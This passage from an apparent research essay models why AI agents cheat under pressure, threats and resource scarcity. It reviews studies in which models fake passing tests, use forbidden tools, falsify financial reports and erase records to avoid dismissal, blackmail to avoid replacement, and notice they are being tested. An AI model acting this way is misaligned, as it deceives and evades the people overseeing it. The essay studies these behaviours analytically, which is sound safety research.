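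Plain descriptions of the problem reduced cheating. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, one model's cheating rate fell from 86 to 44 percent. In another experiment without labels, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. These results suggest that what agents call an act affects whether they do it, as the worry about renaming predicts. The warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

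Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The experiment can't show whether this reflects a reward term, a very strong default or something close to a hard constraint. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks far more often than a competing model from OpenAI, so Claude's resistance to hacking may depend on the model version or the setting.

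Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. Deletion would remove the example, the method and any hint of permission together, so even if it worked, the test would not show which of these had mattered. An experiment could separate their effects by telling some agents only that a teammate had cheated and been accepted, and showing others the code without saying whether it was accepted. Varying the agents' token budgets would also help show whether their default behavior had changed, since a default should matter more when tokens are scarce.

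## Behavior under pressure

Vaid's agents faced a test that no honest program could pass, and they cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. Researchers often call such conditions pressure, but the word covers several changes that tend to occur together. The agent may have more to gain by cheating, the honest route may be blocked, someone may threaten to shut the agent down, or it may already have failed several times. These changes affect different parts of the decision, so an agent that stays honest under one of them may still cheat under another.

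### What pressure changes

In the coding example, the stakes are the reward for passing the test multiplied by the difference between the fake's chance of passing and the repair's. Doubling the reward from ten points to twenty therefore gives the agent more reason to choose the fake only if the repair might fail.

The table shows the honest option's score minus the fake's, using the token costs from the first example. The fake always passes. When a repair is impossible, the honest option is to stop and report the problem, which takes almost no tokens and still earns five extra points for the agent with the reward term.

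| Situation | Reward term | Surcharge | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing earns 10, repair always works | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Passing earns 20, repair always works | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Passing earns 10, repair works 90% of the time | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Passing earns 20, repair works 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Passing earns 10, repair impossible | −4 | −4 | −9 |
| Passing earns 10, repair impossible, failure costs the agent ten later tasks | −114 | −64 | −104 |

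Higher stakes weaken the reward term and the surcharge equally, as the algebra for a single choice showed. The discount fails sooner as stakes rise, and it fails completely when the route is blocked. It reduced the effort of tracing the bug, but no reduction in effort makes an impossible repair worth attempting, and stopping already took so little effort that the discount could barely reduce it further.

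The reward term and the surcharge give an agent different incentives when it is threatened with shutdown. In the last row, an agent that fails the test loses ten later tasks, all of which it could have done honestly. Each task would have been worth eleven points to the agent with the reward term and six to the agent with the surcharge. The agent with the reward term therefore loses more if it is shut down, so it has a stronger reason to fake the test now in order to be honest later. This assumes that it counts its future honesty in full. If it gets the reward only for the honesty of its present act, the two agents again have equally strong reasons to fake the test.

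Repeated failure makes the agent less confident that it can succeed. Suppose it starts out 90 percent sure that it can fix the bug, and each attempt at a fixable bug works half the time. The chance that its next attempt succeeds falls from 45 percent at the start to 26 percent after three failures. If passing earns ten points, the stakes rise from 5.5 to 7.4 points, even though the reward for passing hasn't changed. Failures also use up tokens, which may make effort count more heavily against reward. They also fill a language model's context with errors and abandoned attempts, which may change its default policy.

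Higher stakes weaken a habit of honesty too, but whether the habit holds when a route is blocked depends on what it covers. An agent may have made thousands of honest repairs but rarely reported that it couldn't make one. Its habit would then be strong but no longer helpful, like that of Piray and Daw's agent after the goal moved to another room. Only a hard constraint holds under all four kinds of pressure.

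### Rewards and threats in people

Rewards and penalties can change people's behavior in different ways, even when the amounts are the same. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* (Leng, Yee and colleagues, 2021), 32 people did the ink-naming task in intervals of 8 to 12 seconds, answering as many items as they liked. They earned one or ten cents for each correct answer and lost one or ten cents for each mistake. Larger rewards made people faster without making them less accurate, while larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. A second experiment with 65 people found the same pattern.

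The researchers explain this with a standard model of quick decisions, in which a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The drift rate is how fast evidence for the right answer builds up, and the threshold is how much evidence the person wants before answering. In the simplest version, with both set to one, the person is wrong 12 percent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds to decide. Doubling either one cuts errors to 2 percent, but doubling the drift rate shortens the decision to 0.48 seconds, while doubling the threshold lengthens it to 1.93 seconds. In the experiments, larger rewards made people more efficient, raising the drift rate and slightly lowering the threshold, while larger penalties made them more cautious, mainly raising the threshold.

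Leng and colleagues assume that people maximize:

(R × accuracy − P × error rate) / time per answer − E × drift rate²

R is how much a person values a correct answer, P is how much they mind a mistake, and E is the weight they give to effort. Without the effort cost, the best drift rate would be infinite. The best strategy depends only on R/E and P/E, so halving E has the same effect as doubling both R and P. The experiment is therefore evidence for an effort cost, but it can't distinguish someone who finds concentration easy from someone who cares more about the money.

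*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans of people doing a related task. The ventral striatum and the rear part of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) responded more to rewards, while the inferior frontal gyrus and a part of the dACC nearer the front responded more to penalties. A single number for "what is at stake" may therefore be too simple to describe human motivation.

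These experiments penalized people for mistakes, which they could avoid by slowing down. Tests of AI systems usually threaten the agent with a penalty for failing to finish, which slowing down doesn't prevent. Leng and colleagues didn't test such a threat on people, but their model predicts that when a correct answer prevents a loss, people should work faster and settle for less evidence, as they do for a reward. If AI agents are similar, a warning such as "finish or we will replace you" would encourage haste, and only a penalty for breaking the rules would encourage caution.

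### Safe tools that always fail

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve language models a choice between a safe tool and a forbidden one. Its 5,874 tasks combine 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure. The scenarios involve cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and AI systems that copy or protect themselves. All the tools were simulated. The instructions named the forbidden tool, described the harm it would do, and stated that either tool would complete the task. But the safe tool always returned an error, and the model was told that the fault lay in the system behind the tool, so it had nothing to debug.

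As long as the model avoided the forbidden tool, it received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. These ranged from automated notices to notes from senior executives. In each run, the messages dealt with time, money, scarce resources, threats to the model, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Deadlines, money and power raise the stakes, while scarce resources make effort more burdensome. Weaker oversight makes punishment for a violation less likely.

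The table shows how often some of the models used the forbidden tool. The last column comes from runs in which the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | Before any message | By the last message | By the last message, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
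| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

A model's behavior before the messages poorly predicted its behavior after them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same before the messages but more than 65 percentage points apart afterward. The models almost always answered correctly when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations.

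The safe tool failed from the beginning, so the honest route was already blocked in the first column. The rise from the first column to the second does not isolate the effect of the messages, because the first column covers one round of up to twelve turns and the second covers as many as thirteen rounds. If a model had a 4.7 percent chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, whatever the messages contained, it would have used the tool in up to 46.5 percent of tasks by the end. GPT-4o's rates were 4.7 percent in the first column and 46.1 percent in the second.

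That calculation gives an upper limit for what repetition alone could do, since a model that refuses once in a scenario is likely to refuse again. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the limit is 39 percent, half of its actual rate, so something about the later rounds made that model more willing to use the forbidden tool. For Claude Sonnet 4 the limit is 38 percent, well above its actual rate. Measuring how much the pressure itself contributed would require a control group that received twelve neutral messages, such as a request to continue.

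The average violation came early, at about the second or third message, although the messages started out mild. At the lowest intensity, for instance, the deadline was more than six months away. This is evidence that repeated failure and repeated requests mattered more than high stakes, but it is weak because the tasks on which a model gives in most easily drop out first.

The benchmark also gave the models no way to end the task before the messages ran out, except by using the forbidden tool. In the earlier example, the agent could end an impossible task by reporting the problem. Here, when a model declared that it was giving up, as GPT-4o did in about half of its rounds, the simulation moved on to the next, more urgent message. A real user might well keep insisting too, but many would accept an honest explanation, and the benchmark can't show what the models would do in that case.

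All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. In Vaid's experiments, the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 always reported that its route was blocked, but the instructions made honesty easier by telling agents to stop and explain.

### What was the value attached to?

The harmless names made the largest difference to some of the models that had seemed safest. In one scenario, a tool named "force privilege escalation for log access" became "enable direct log access mode". The tool did the same thing under either name, and the instructions still described the harm, but o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent.

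If o4-mini's restraint had depended only on the harm, renaming the tool should have made little difference. Much of the restraint seems to have depended on the name, but not all of it, because o4-mini still didn't use the renamed tool in 41 percent of tasks. A name is also evidence about what a tool does, so a model might reasonably have taken the milder name as a sign that the warning was exaggerated.

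Default policies offer a simple explanation for why renaming the tools increased misuse. A language model has to write a tool's name to use it. After safety training, a model seldom writes names that sound like an attack, so writing one departs much further from its default than writing "enable direct log access mode". The new names raised the log-odds of misuse by 1.7 to 2.0 for o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and by less than 0.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If this explanation is right, Gemini 2.0 Flash had little default tendency to avoid names that sound like an attack.

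A reward term can also depend on labels. A model rewarded for avoiding whatever it recognizes as an attack will make the same mistake. Renaming a tool therefore shows what a value is attached to, but not whether the value is a reward or a cost. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could rename the tool under several different penalties on effort. In the log-odds formula, a change in the default has the same effect at every penalty, while a change in the reward has less effect as the penalty rises.

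The results also varied by subject. With the original names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4 percent of the biology tasks and 31 percent of the cybersecurity tasks. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models know more about code and so more easily see the forbidden route as workable. Safety training may also have concentrated on biology. In either case, a single number for how much a model values safety would not show this difference.

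### When the rules rule out the goal

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested five models on tasks in which the goal conflicts with a rule. In one example, an agent has to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule forbids air travel. The agent looks up trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. After several more searches, it books a flight and says the urgency justifies an exception.

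The researchers measured the share of safety checks that each agent passed. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's share fell from 71 to 55 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69 to 47 percent. The paper describes this as trading safety for success. That fits GPT-4o, which reached its goals more often under pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its goals less often. Success also includes well-explained refusals of impossible tasks, so the success rate doesn't show how much the violations themselves helped.

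GPT-4o scored the agents' reasoning from zero to five for how far they had argued themselves into breaking a rule. Qwen3-8B, a small model, received 1.6, and GPT-4o itself received 4.6. Jiang and Tang conclude that small models mostly lose track of the rules, while capable ones remember them and argue for an exception. However, GPT-4o may have been quicker to recognize arguments in its own style. Jiang and Tang also argue that asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan made its behavior worse. Under pressure, it passed 53 percent of checks with the self-criticism and 55 percent without it, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

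These excuses could fit the surcharge model in two ways. Calling the flight an exception may remove the surcharge, as renaming the tool seems to have done. Or the surcharge may be the effort of writing the excuse, if training has left the agent unable to break a rule without first reasoning at length. In that case, preventing the agent from writing the excuse should make it follow the rule. If the agent has already decided to break the rule and doesn't need the excuse to do so, preventing the excuse should have no effect.

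One comparison in the paper separates stakes from feasibility by removing the urgency from the Tokyo task and leaving the trains unchanged. Without the urgency, the agent apologized and explained that no permitted route would arrive in time. The route was equally blocked in both versions, so the urgency must have made the difference, though this is only one case.

The paper's main remedy was to hide urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that plans. Under high pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of passed checks from 47 to 56 percent, but GPT-4o's by less than two percentage points. Because the method hides urgency and failure together, the improvement can't be traced to either one. In a preliminary test, the researchers left urgency out and either extended the task beyond fifty steps or made the tools unreliable. Agents followed fewer of the rules in both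 versions. Repeated failure may have weakened their commitment to the rules, or they may have lost track of the rules in a longer and messier record.

A better experiment would test agents with the honest route open and with it blocked, each under high and low urgency. If urgency works only by raising the stakes, it should make no difference when the honest route is open and reliable, because honest work then brings the same reward as cheating. If agents still cheat more under high urgency in that case, urgency must also be changing their defaults or how much they care about the rule.

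### Threats to the agent

In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four language models each played a company's financial manager five times. They calculated the company's results from its records and reported them to the board. The instructions said that the model would be dismissed after consecutive losses and that its work might go unchecked. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three.

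In all 20 runs, the agent wrote accurate reports for the profitable years. It invented a profit in 7 of the 20 reports for the first year of losses, 10 for the second, and 14 for the third. In many of these runs, it also overwrote the company's records, which destroyed the evidence.

The agents could report accurately every year, so they weren't stuck like the agents with the failing tools. But honesty could no longer prevent their dismissal. The increase from year to year fits a response to a growing threat. It could also reflect a wish to please the board, since a loss is bad news whether or not the agent is dismissed for it. A version with the same losses and no threat of dismissal would help distinguish the two motives.

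The same paper introduces a benchmark of 1,000 short dilemmas. In each one, the model can accept its own shutdown or prevent it by doing something harmful. Lu and colleagues asked twenty models for two answers: one that users would see, and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden and guide the model's real actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 1 percent of its visible answers and 93 percent of its hidden ones.

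These hidden answers may not reveal much about what the models would do. Asking for both a public thought and a secret one invites a model to write a character with something to hide. One Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, choosing harm in 25 percent of its visible answers and 1 percent of its hidden ones. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for a single answer, it chose harm in 4 percent of cases. When they asked for two, it chose harm in 16 percent of its visible answers and 46 percent of its hidden ones. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to find out a model's real thoughts.

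The single-answer version also suggests why a model might resist shutdown. The researchers added different sentences to the dilemmas and counted the harmful choices again. A reminder that the mission mattered most, and that the model couldn't help anyone once it was shut down, raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices from 8 to 46 percent. A reminder of how much good the model had done for society raised it to only 15 percent. The mission reminder also had the largest effect on the other two models tested. This fits the last row of the coding table, where the agent resists shutdown because of the tasks it could still do. But the mission reminder also included an instruction about what to treat as most important, and the models may simply have followed it.

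*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that breaks rules to keep itself running from one that breaks them out of loyalty to a particular user. In the paper's formula, both agents maximize usefulness minus a fixed penalty, which applies whenever an act's risk exceeds some limit. The penalty could represent a reward term or an added effort cost, because the formula has no separate term for effort. Since the penalty is fixed, an agent that has decided to break a rule has no reason to break it only slightly. In the picture experiment, by contrast, people cheated less when the lie was bigger.

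Most of the ten models in that study broke the rules in more than 65 percent of runs. These high rates partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the dilemmas. A language model scored each draft for how sharp its conflict was, and the program rewrote those that scored too low. The results therefore apply to unusually hard cases and don't measure how often such cases arise.

### Desperation and calm

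Researchers can also change the model's internal state without changing the task. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a pattern such as "desperate" appeared during other work, and strengthen or weaken it, which they call steering. The study doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

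In one task, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" pattern was weak at that point, grew stronger with each failure, and peaked when Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The pattern faded once the tests passed. It also appeared in a long coding session when Claude noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

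Steering showed that the pattern affected Claude's behavior. On a set of impossible coding tasks, strengthening "desperate" made Claude cheat more, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. In a blackmail test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of these scenarios. Strengthening "desperate" raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone.

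Weakening the "nervous" pattern also led to more blackmail, as though the model had become less hesitant. Such hesitancy loosely resembles the caution that penalties produced in people. Some unpleasant emotions may restrain the model, which is a reason not to treat all of them as danger signs.

Claude's reasoning didn't always show its desperation. When the researchers weakened the internal pattern for "calm", the reasoning included outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring the internal patterns as an early warning, since someone who checked only the model's writing could miss the pressure.

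Steering leaves the real stakes and the difficulty of the task unchanged, so neither can account for its effects. This makes it a cleaner experiment than most tests of pressure, but it doesn't show which part of the decision desperation changes. Desperation might make success seem more valuable, as higher stakes would. Or it might change the model's default policy, since language models learn from human writing, where desperate characters probably cheat and blackmail more often than calm ones.

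Steering the model toward desperation on tasks it can solve honestly would help show whether desperation magnifies the stakes or weakens the honest default. Suppose an agent's honest default has log-odds of three, and cheating would gain it nothing. If desperation only magnifies the stakes, the agent stays honest 95 percent of the time, because the gain from cheating is still zero. If desperation lowers the default log-odds by two, the agent stays honest only 73 percent of the time.

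## When resources are scarce, and when they are plentiful

An agent that runs short of tokens, time or money may cut back on all its work, including honest work. Two of the experiments on pressure involved scarcity. PropensityBench used messages about scarce resources, and the other experiment looked at Claude's "desperate" pattern as its token budget ran down. The example of the doubled token cost showed that scarcity can weaken a reward for honesty while strengthening a surcharge on dishonesty. Plentiful resources should have the opposite effect.

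### How a budget sets the price of effort

Few agents face an explicit price for effort. Most have a budget, such as a daily allowance of tokens, and more work than the budget covers. Suppose the coding agent can spend its allowance on three kinds of work, and a unit of effort is again 10,000 tokens:

- urgent requests, which earn 1 point per unit and would take 40 units in all
- maintenance, which earns 0.6 points per unit and would take 50 units
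- tidying old code, which earns 0.1 points per unit and would take 60 units

With a budget of 30 units, the agent handles only urgent requests, and an extra unit would earn 1 point. With 70 units, it finishes the urgent requests and moves on to maintenance, so an extra unit would earn 0.6 points. With 120 units, an extra unit would go to tidying and earn 0.1 points. With 200 units, the agent runs out of useful work, and an extra unit would earn nothing.

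Economists call the value of one extra unit of effort the shadow price of the budget, which is λ in the earlier formulas. When a new task comes in, the agent should subtract λ points for each unit of effort it uses, because that unit would earn λ points elsewhere. *e1* (Kleinman, Trager and colleagues, 2025) formulates this trade-off both ways for models that reason before they answer. In one version, the model maximizes E[R − λT], where R is the task reward and T is the number of tokens. In the other, it maximizes R while keeping T under a limit.

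People may also respond to something like a shadow price. Otto and colleagues cite studies in which the value of people's alternatives partly explained changes in their mental effort, fatigue and boredom.

### One bug, four budgets

Now the agent gets a bug that it can either repair or pretend to repair. A real repair earns 10 points and takes 8 units of effort, while a fake one earns 11 points and takes 2 units. An agent with no relevant values always fakes the repair, because faking earns more points and takes less effort.

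The table compares three agents that value honesty. The first has a reward term of five points for the repair. The second has a surcharge that raises the fake's effort from 2 units to 10. The third has a discount that lowers the repair's effort from 8 units to 4. Each cell gives the net points for the repair, then for the fake.

| Budget | Price of effort (λ) | Reward term | Surcharge | Discount |
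|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7, 9 | 2, 1 | 6, 9 |
| 70 | 0.6 | 10.2, 9.8 | 5.2, 5 | 7.6, 9.8 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 14.2, 10.8 | 9.2, 10 | 9.6, 10.8 |
| 200 | 0 | 15, 11 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 |

The repair's lead over the fake is:

- with the reward term, 4 − 6λ
- with the surcharge, 2λ − 1
- with the discount, −1 − 2λ

The agent with the reward term is honest only while λ is below 2/3, and the agent with the surcharge only while λ is above 1/2. The discount doesn't make the agent honest at any value of λ. To do that, it would have to make the repair take less effort than the fake.

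These results assume that the agent must either repair the bug or fake the test. If it can also stop and report that the bug is still there, which takes almost no effort, extreme scarcity favors stopping. The agent with the surcharge stops once λ passes 1.25, when the effort of the repair outweighs the ten points it earns. If the agent with the reward term also gets its five points for an honest report, it fakes the test when λ is between 2/3 and 3, and stops and reports when λ is higher. This agent is therefore more dangerous under moderate scarcity than under extreme scarcity.

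An agent can also hold honesty in both ways. With a reward term of v points and a surcharge of c units, the repair leads by:

v − 1 + λ(c − 6)

This is positive at every λ if v exceeds the one point at stake and c is at least the six units of effort that the fake saves. A reward term of 1.1 points and a surcharge of six units would together be enough. The reward term alone would fail at any λ above about 0.02, and the surcharge alone would never work.

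### If effort were almost free

Surcharges fail when resources are plentiful, which is most worrying for a very capable system with a lot of computing power. At a λ of 0.01, eight extra units of effort subtract only 0.08 points. To outweigh one point of stakes, the surcharge would have to exceed 106 units. A habit of honesty has the same weakness, as the earlier comparison of habits and rewards showed.

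This argument assumes that a surcharge matters less as effort becomes less of a constraint, but that depends on the reason for the change. If the agent has more computing power, λ falls and the surcharge stays at eight units, as in the table. If the agent becomes more skilled, λ may stay the same while each task takes fewer units. If everything, including the surcharge, takes a tenth as much effort, the agent is honest only when λ is above 5. But if skill doesn't reduce the surcharge, so that a fake still takes eight extra units, λ only has to be above 0.14. When the surcharge is the effort an agent spends arguing itself into cheating, it may shrink as the agent gets faster at arguing. A compulsory review that always uses 80,000 tokens would hold up better.

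A large budget doesn't guarantee a low price of effort either. In the example, λ reaches zero only because the agent runs out of useful work. An agent with an ambitious enough goal may always have another use for a token, so its price of effort could stay high however much computing power it had. If effort means divergence from a default policy, it isn't clear that extra tokens would lower the price at all, because training might leave the agent with a fixed reluctance to depart from that policy.

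Plentiful resources also remove a common reason to cheat. If the repair and the fake both earned ten points, an agent with no relevant values would prefer the fake by 6λ points, and this preference would vanish as λ approached zero. Even a tiny reward term favoring the repair would then keep the agent honest. The danger remains when cheating earns more than honest work could with any amount of effort.

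A reward term can also fail in those cases. A very capable system may have opportunities that a weaker one lacks, so its stakes may exceed the reward term even as its cost of effort falls.

### More reasoning, more honesty

If an AI were honest only out of habit, or only because lying took extra effort, then making it easier for the AI to think should make it less honest. But *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that language models became more honest when they reasoned before answering.

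The researchers gave models dilemmas between an honest and a deceptive option, and varied how much a person would lose by being honest. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either chose immediately or first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, they favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time, and less often as the potential loss grew. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but its honesty hardly differed between low, medium and high thinking levels.

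This contradicts a model in which honesty is only a cost, but it is compatible with an agent that has both an honest default and a reward term. Suppose the default log-odds of honesty are one and the reward term is three points. When honesty costs one point, lowering λ from five to one raises honesty from 80 to 95 percent. When honesty costs five points, more than the reward term, the same change lowers honesty from 65 to 27 percent. So if reasoning works by lowering λ, it should reduce honesty in the dilemmas where honesty costs the most. These data could test that prediction because they vary both the cost of honesty and the length of reasoning.

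But longer reasoning may not mean that effort was more plentiful. The researchers told the open models how long to reason, so those models didn't decide whether the extra sentences were worth the tokens. Each answer was also a single letter, so choosing deception took no more writing than choosing honesty. And the models were recommending what a user should do, which may differ from what they would do themselves if they had something at stake.

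Yuan and colleagues propose instead that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of a model's internal states, so any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to push the model back toward honesty. On this account, reasoning returns the model to its default, whereas in the habit model extra effort helps it depart from its default.

One piece of evidence for this is that deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma or had the model answer again. However, this would happen even if both kinds of answer were equally stable. If a model chose at random each time and was honest 80 percent of the time, its deceptive answers would flip on 80 percent of repeats and its honest ones on 20 percent.

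A test on the model Gemma 3 12B is more convincing. The researchers took pairs of internal states that led to the same answer and moved gradually from one to the other. The model kept favoring the honest answer on all 192 paths between honest states, but it kept favoring the deceptive answer on only 161 paths between deceptive states. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, the two kinds of path differed only slightly, and only after the researchers added noise.

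The models' reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons. When another AI model read the reasoning without the final decision, it correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest decisions but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones. Part of that gap could come from the second model guessing "honest" when unsure. Still, the arguments in the reasoning don't seem to explain why the models chose deception.

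### Running low on stock

Scarcity can also develop while an agent runs a business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, had to pay $2 a day, and went out of business if it missed this payment ten days in a row. Its instructions were to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

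The researchers classified 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, using an AI judge and the simulation's own records. Most of these contained false claims, and others involved manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the agent's stock was in the lowest quarter of its range. That would raise a rate of 12 percent to about 18 percent.

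The finding depends on which judge labels the emails. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 with labels from a Gemini model and to 1.31 with labels from a GPT model. Both confidence intervals included 1, the value that means no effect. Counting only emails that all three judges labeled misaligned gave a ratio of 1.10. But comparing each agent's emails with its own emails at other times gave a ratio of 1.51, so the original result is not explained only by dishonest agents being worse at keeping stock.

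Falling revenue had no detectable effect, although the estimate was very imprecise. If the effect of low stock is real, it may be because an agent with empty shelves needs its rivals to sell or transfer goods, so persuading them matters more. Li and colleagues also suggest that busy agents might skip checking their facts. Only about a fifth of the emails with a checkable claim came right after a relevant check. But 44 percent of the claims that agents had just checked were false, compared with 29 percent of the others. This may be because agents checked mainly when the facts were confusing, but the comparison still gives little reason to think that they made false claims to save effort.

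Low stock means the agents are short of goods, not tokens. To test effort costs, an experimenter would have to limit the agents' computing budgets without changing their stock or bank balances.

### What effort settings reveal

Commercial models already have a control that might work for such a test. FutureSearch describes two kinds, a cap on the number of reasoning tokens and a setting such as "low" or "high" for how deeply the model thinks. If developers published rates of misbehavior at each setting, researchers could see whether honesty rises or falls as effort becomes more plentiful.

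For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability evaluations at the highest reasoning settings and its safety evaluations at the lowest, because most people use the models at low settings. Safety testing at low settings makes sense for estimating typical harm, but if a model's values work as effort costs, its behavior could be worst at high settings.

Another problem with testing at several settings is that a model may be more likely to notice the test at some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI systems. The possibility of being in a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at the "xhigh" setting and 50.6 percent at "max". If Astra behaved better at "max", it might be more honest with more time to think, or it might just have noticed the test more often.

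Extra effort can also make a model less likely to say it doesn't know. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, higher effort sometimes helps but often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. This looks like an honest default weakening when the model can think at length, though a model that reasons its way to a wrong answer isn't necessarily being dishonest.

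Comparing models of different ability is a cruder test. More capable models often need less effort for the same work, so if needing less effort undermined their values, they should misbehave more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. But when OpenAI had Sol and its more capable successor, Astra, continue 54,218 of the company's past coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra.

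Anthropic's models show no simple trend either. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model matches or beats Fable 5 on coding tasks at about half the cost. On overall misbehavior, it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. In the vending simulation, a model's rank in business performance didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails.

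Developers change a model's training as well as its ability, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of tasks taking less effort. They do suggest that differences in training can outweigh any such effect.

### People in a hurry

Time is harder to give up when someone is in a hurry. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 theology students to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some to go straight over, and some that they were already late. Sixty-three percent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45 percent of those told to go straight over and 10 percent of those told they were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan weren't significantly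 more likely to help than the others.

Helping takes time, so a reward term predicts this result. Concern for the man may have been enough to justify a short delay when the students had time to spare, but not when they were late. But someone was waiting for the late students, so stopping would have let that person down. Darley and Batson thought this conflict, rather than callousness, might explain why some of them hurried past.

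Telling the truth usually takes less time than inventing a lie, so being rushed might make people more honest even as it makes them less helpful. In 2017, the behavioral scientist Valerio Capraro found that people under time pressure were more honest in a game where they could mislead another player for money. Capraro, Jonathan Schulz and David Rand found the same in a 2019 study. Yuan and colleagues contrast these results with their own, in which models became more honest when they deliberated more.

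Other experiments on people have produced conflicting results. In 2012, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported that time pressure made people lie more about private die rolls, but two later attempts to replicate one of their experiments found no such effect. Nils Köbis and colleagues combined many studies in 2019 and concluded that relying on intuition increases lying when the lie has no specific victim, but makes no clear difference when it does.

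A single habit of honesty can't account for that pattern. Perhaps people have a stronger habit of honesty toward a particular person than toward an experimenter's budget. But the memory-load experiments by Reis and colleagues usually had the opposite result for die rolls, so the result may also depend on how an experiment limits people's thinking.

### People short of money

Poverty is a longer-lasting kind of scarcity. In a study published in 2020, Suparee Boonmanunt, Agne Kajackaite and Stephan Meier gave rice farmers in Thailand a chance to cheat for money, either before the harvest, when they were poorer, or after it. Being poorer didn't itself increase cheating, but reminding farmers of the social norm against cheating reduced cheating only after the harvest. The reminder may have added a reward for honesty that was too small to matter when money was short, or worried farmers may have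 given it less attention.

In another field experiment, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, varying the contents to find out why people returned them. Rich households returned more envelopes. After accounting for the pressures of poverty and for how much more the same money is worth to a poor household, the researchers concluded in a 2017 paper that the two groups cared about other people equally.

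A shortage of money raises the stakes, because the gain from cheating is worth more. It may also make effort harder to spare, since people under financial strain may have less time for errands such as returning a stranger's mail. The experiment with farmers suggests that these changes don't always lead to more cheating.

### Starved fruit flies

Hungry animals sometimes give up a mental function altogether. Otto and colleagues describe research in which starved fruit flies stopped forming long-term memories, a process that takes a lot of energy and can make a fly less likely to survive a shortage of food or water. Yet the starved flies' brains represented food cues more precisely. The flies saved energy on a function that would help them later while improving one they needed immediately. An AI agent that economized in the same way might drop its checks for long-term side effects before it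 dropped anything that helped it finish the current task.

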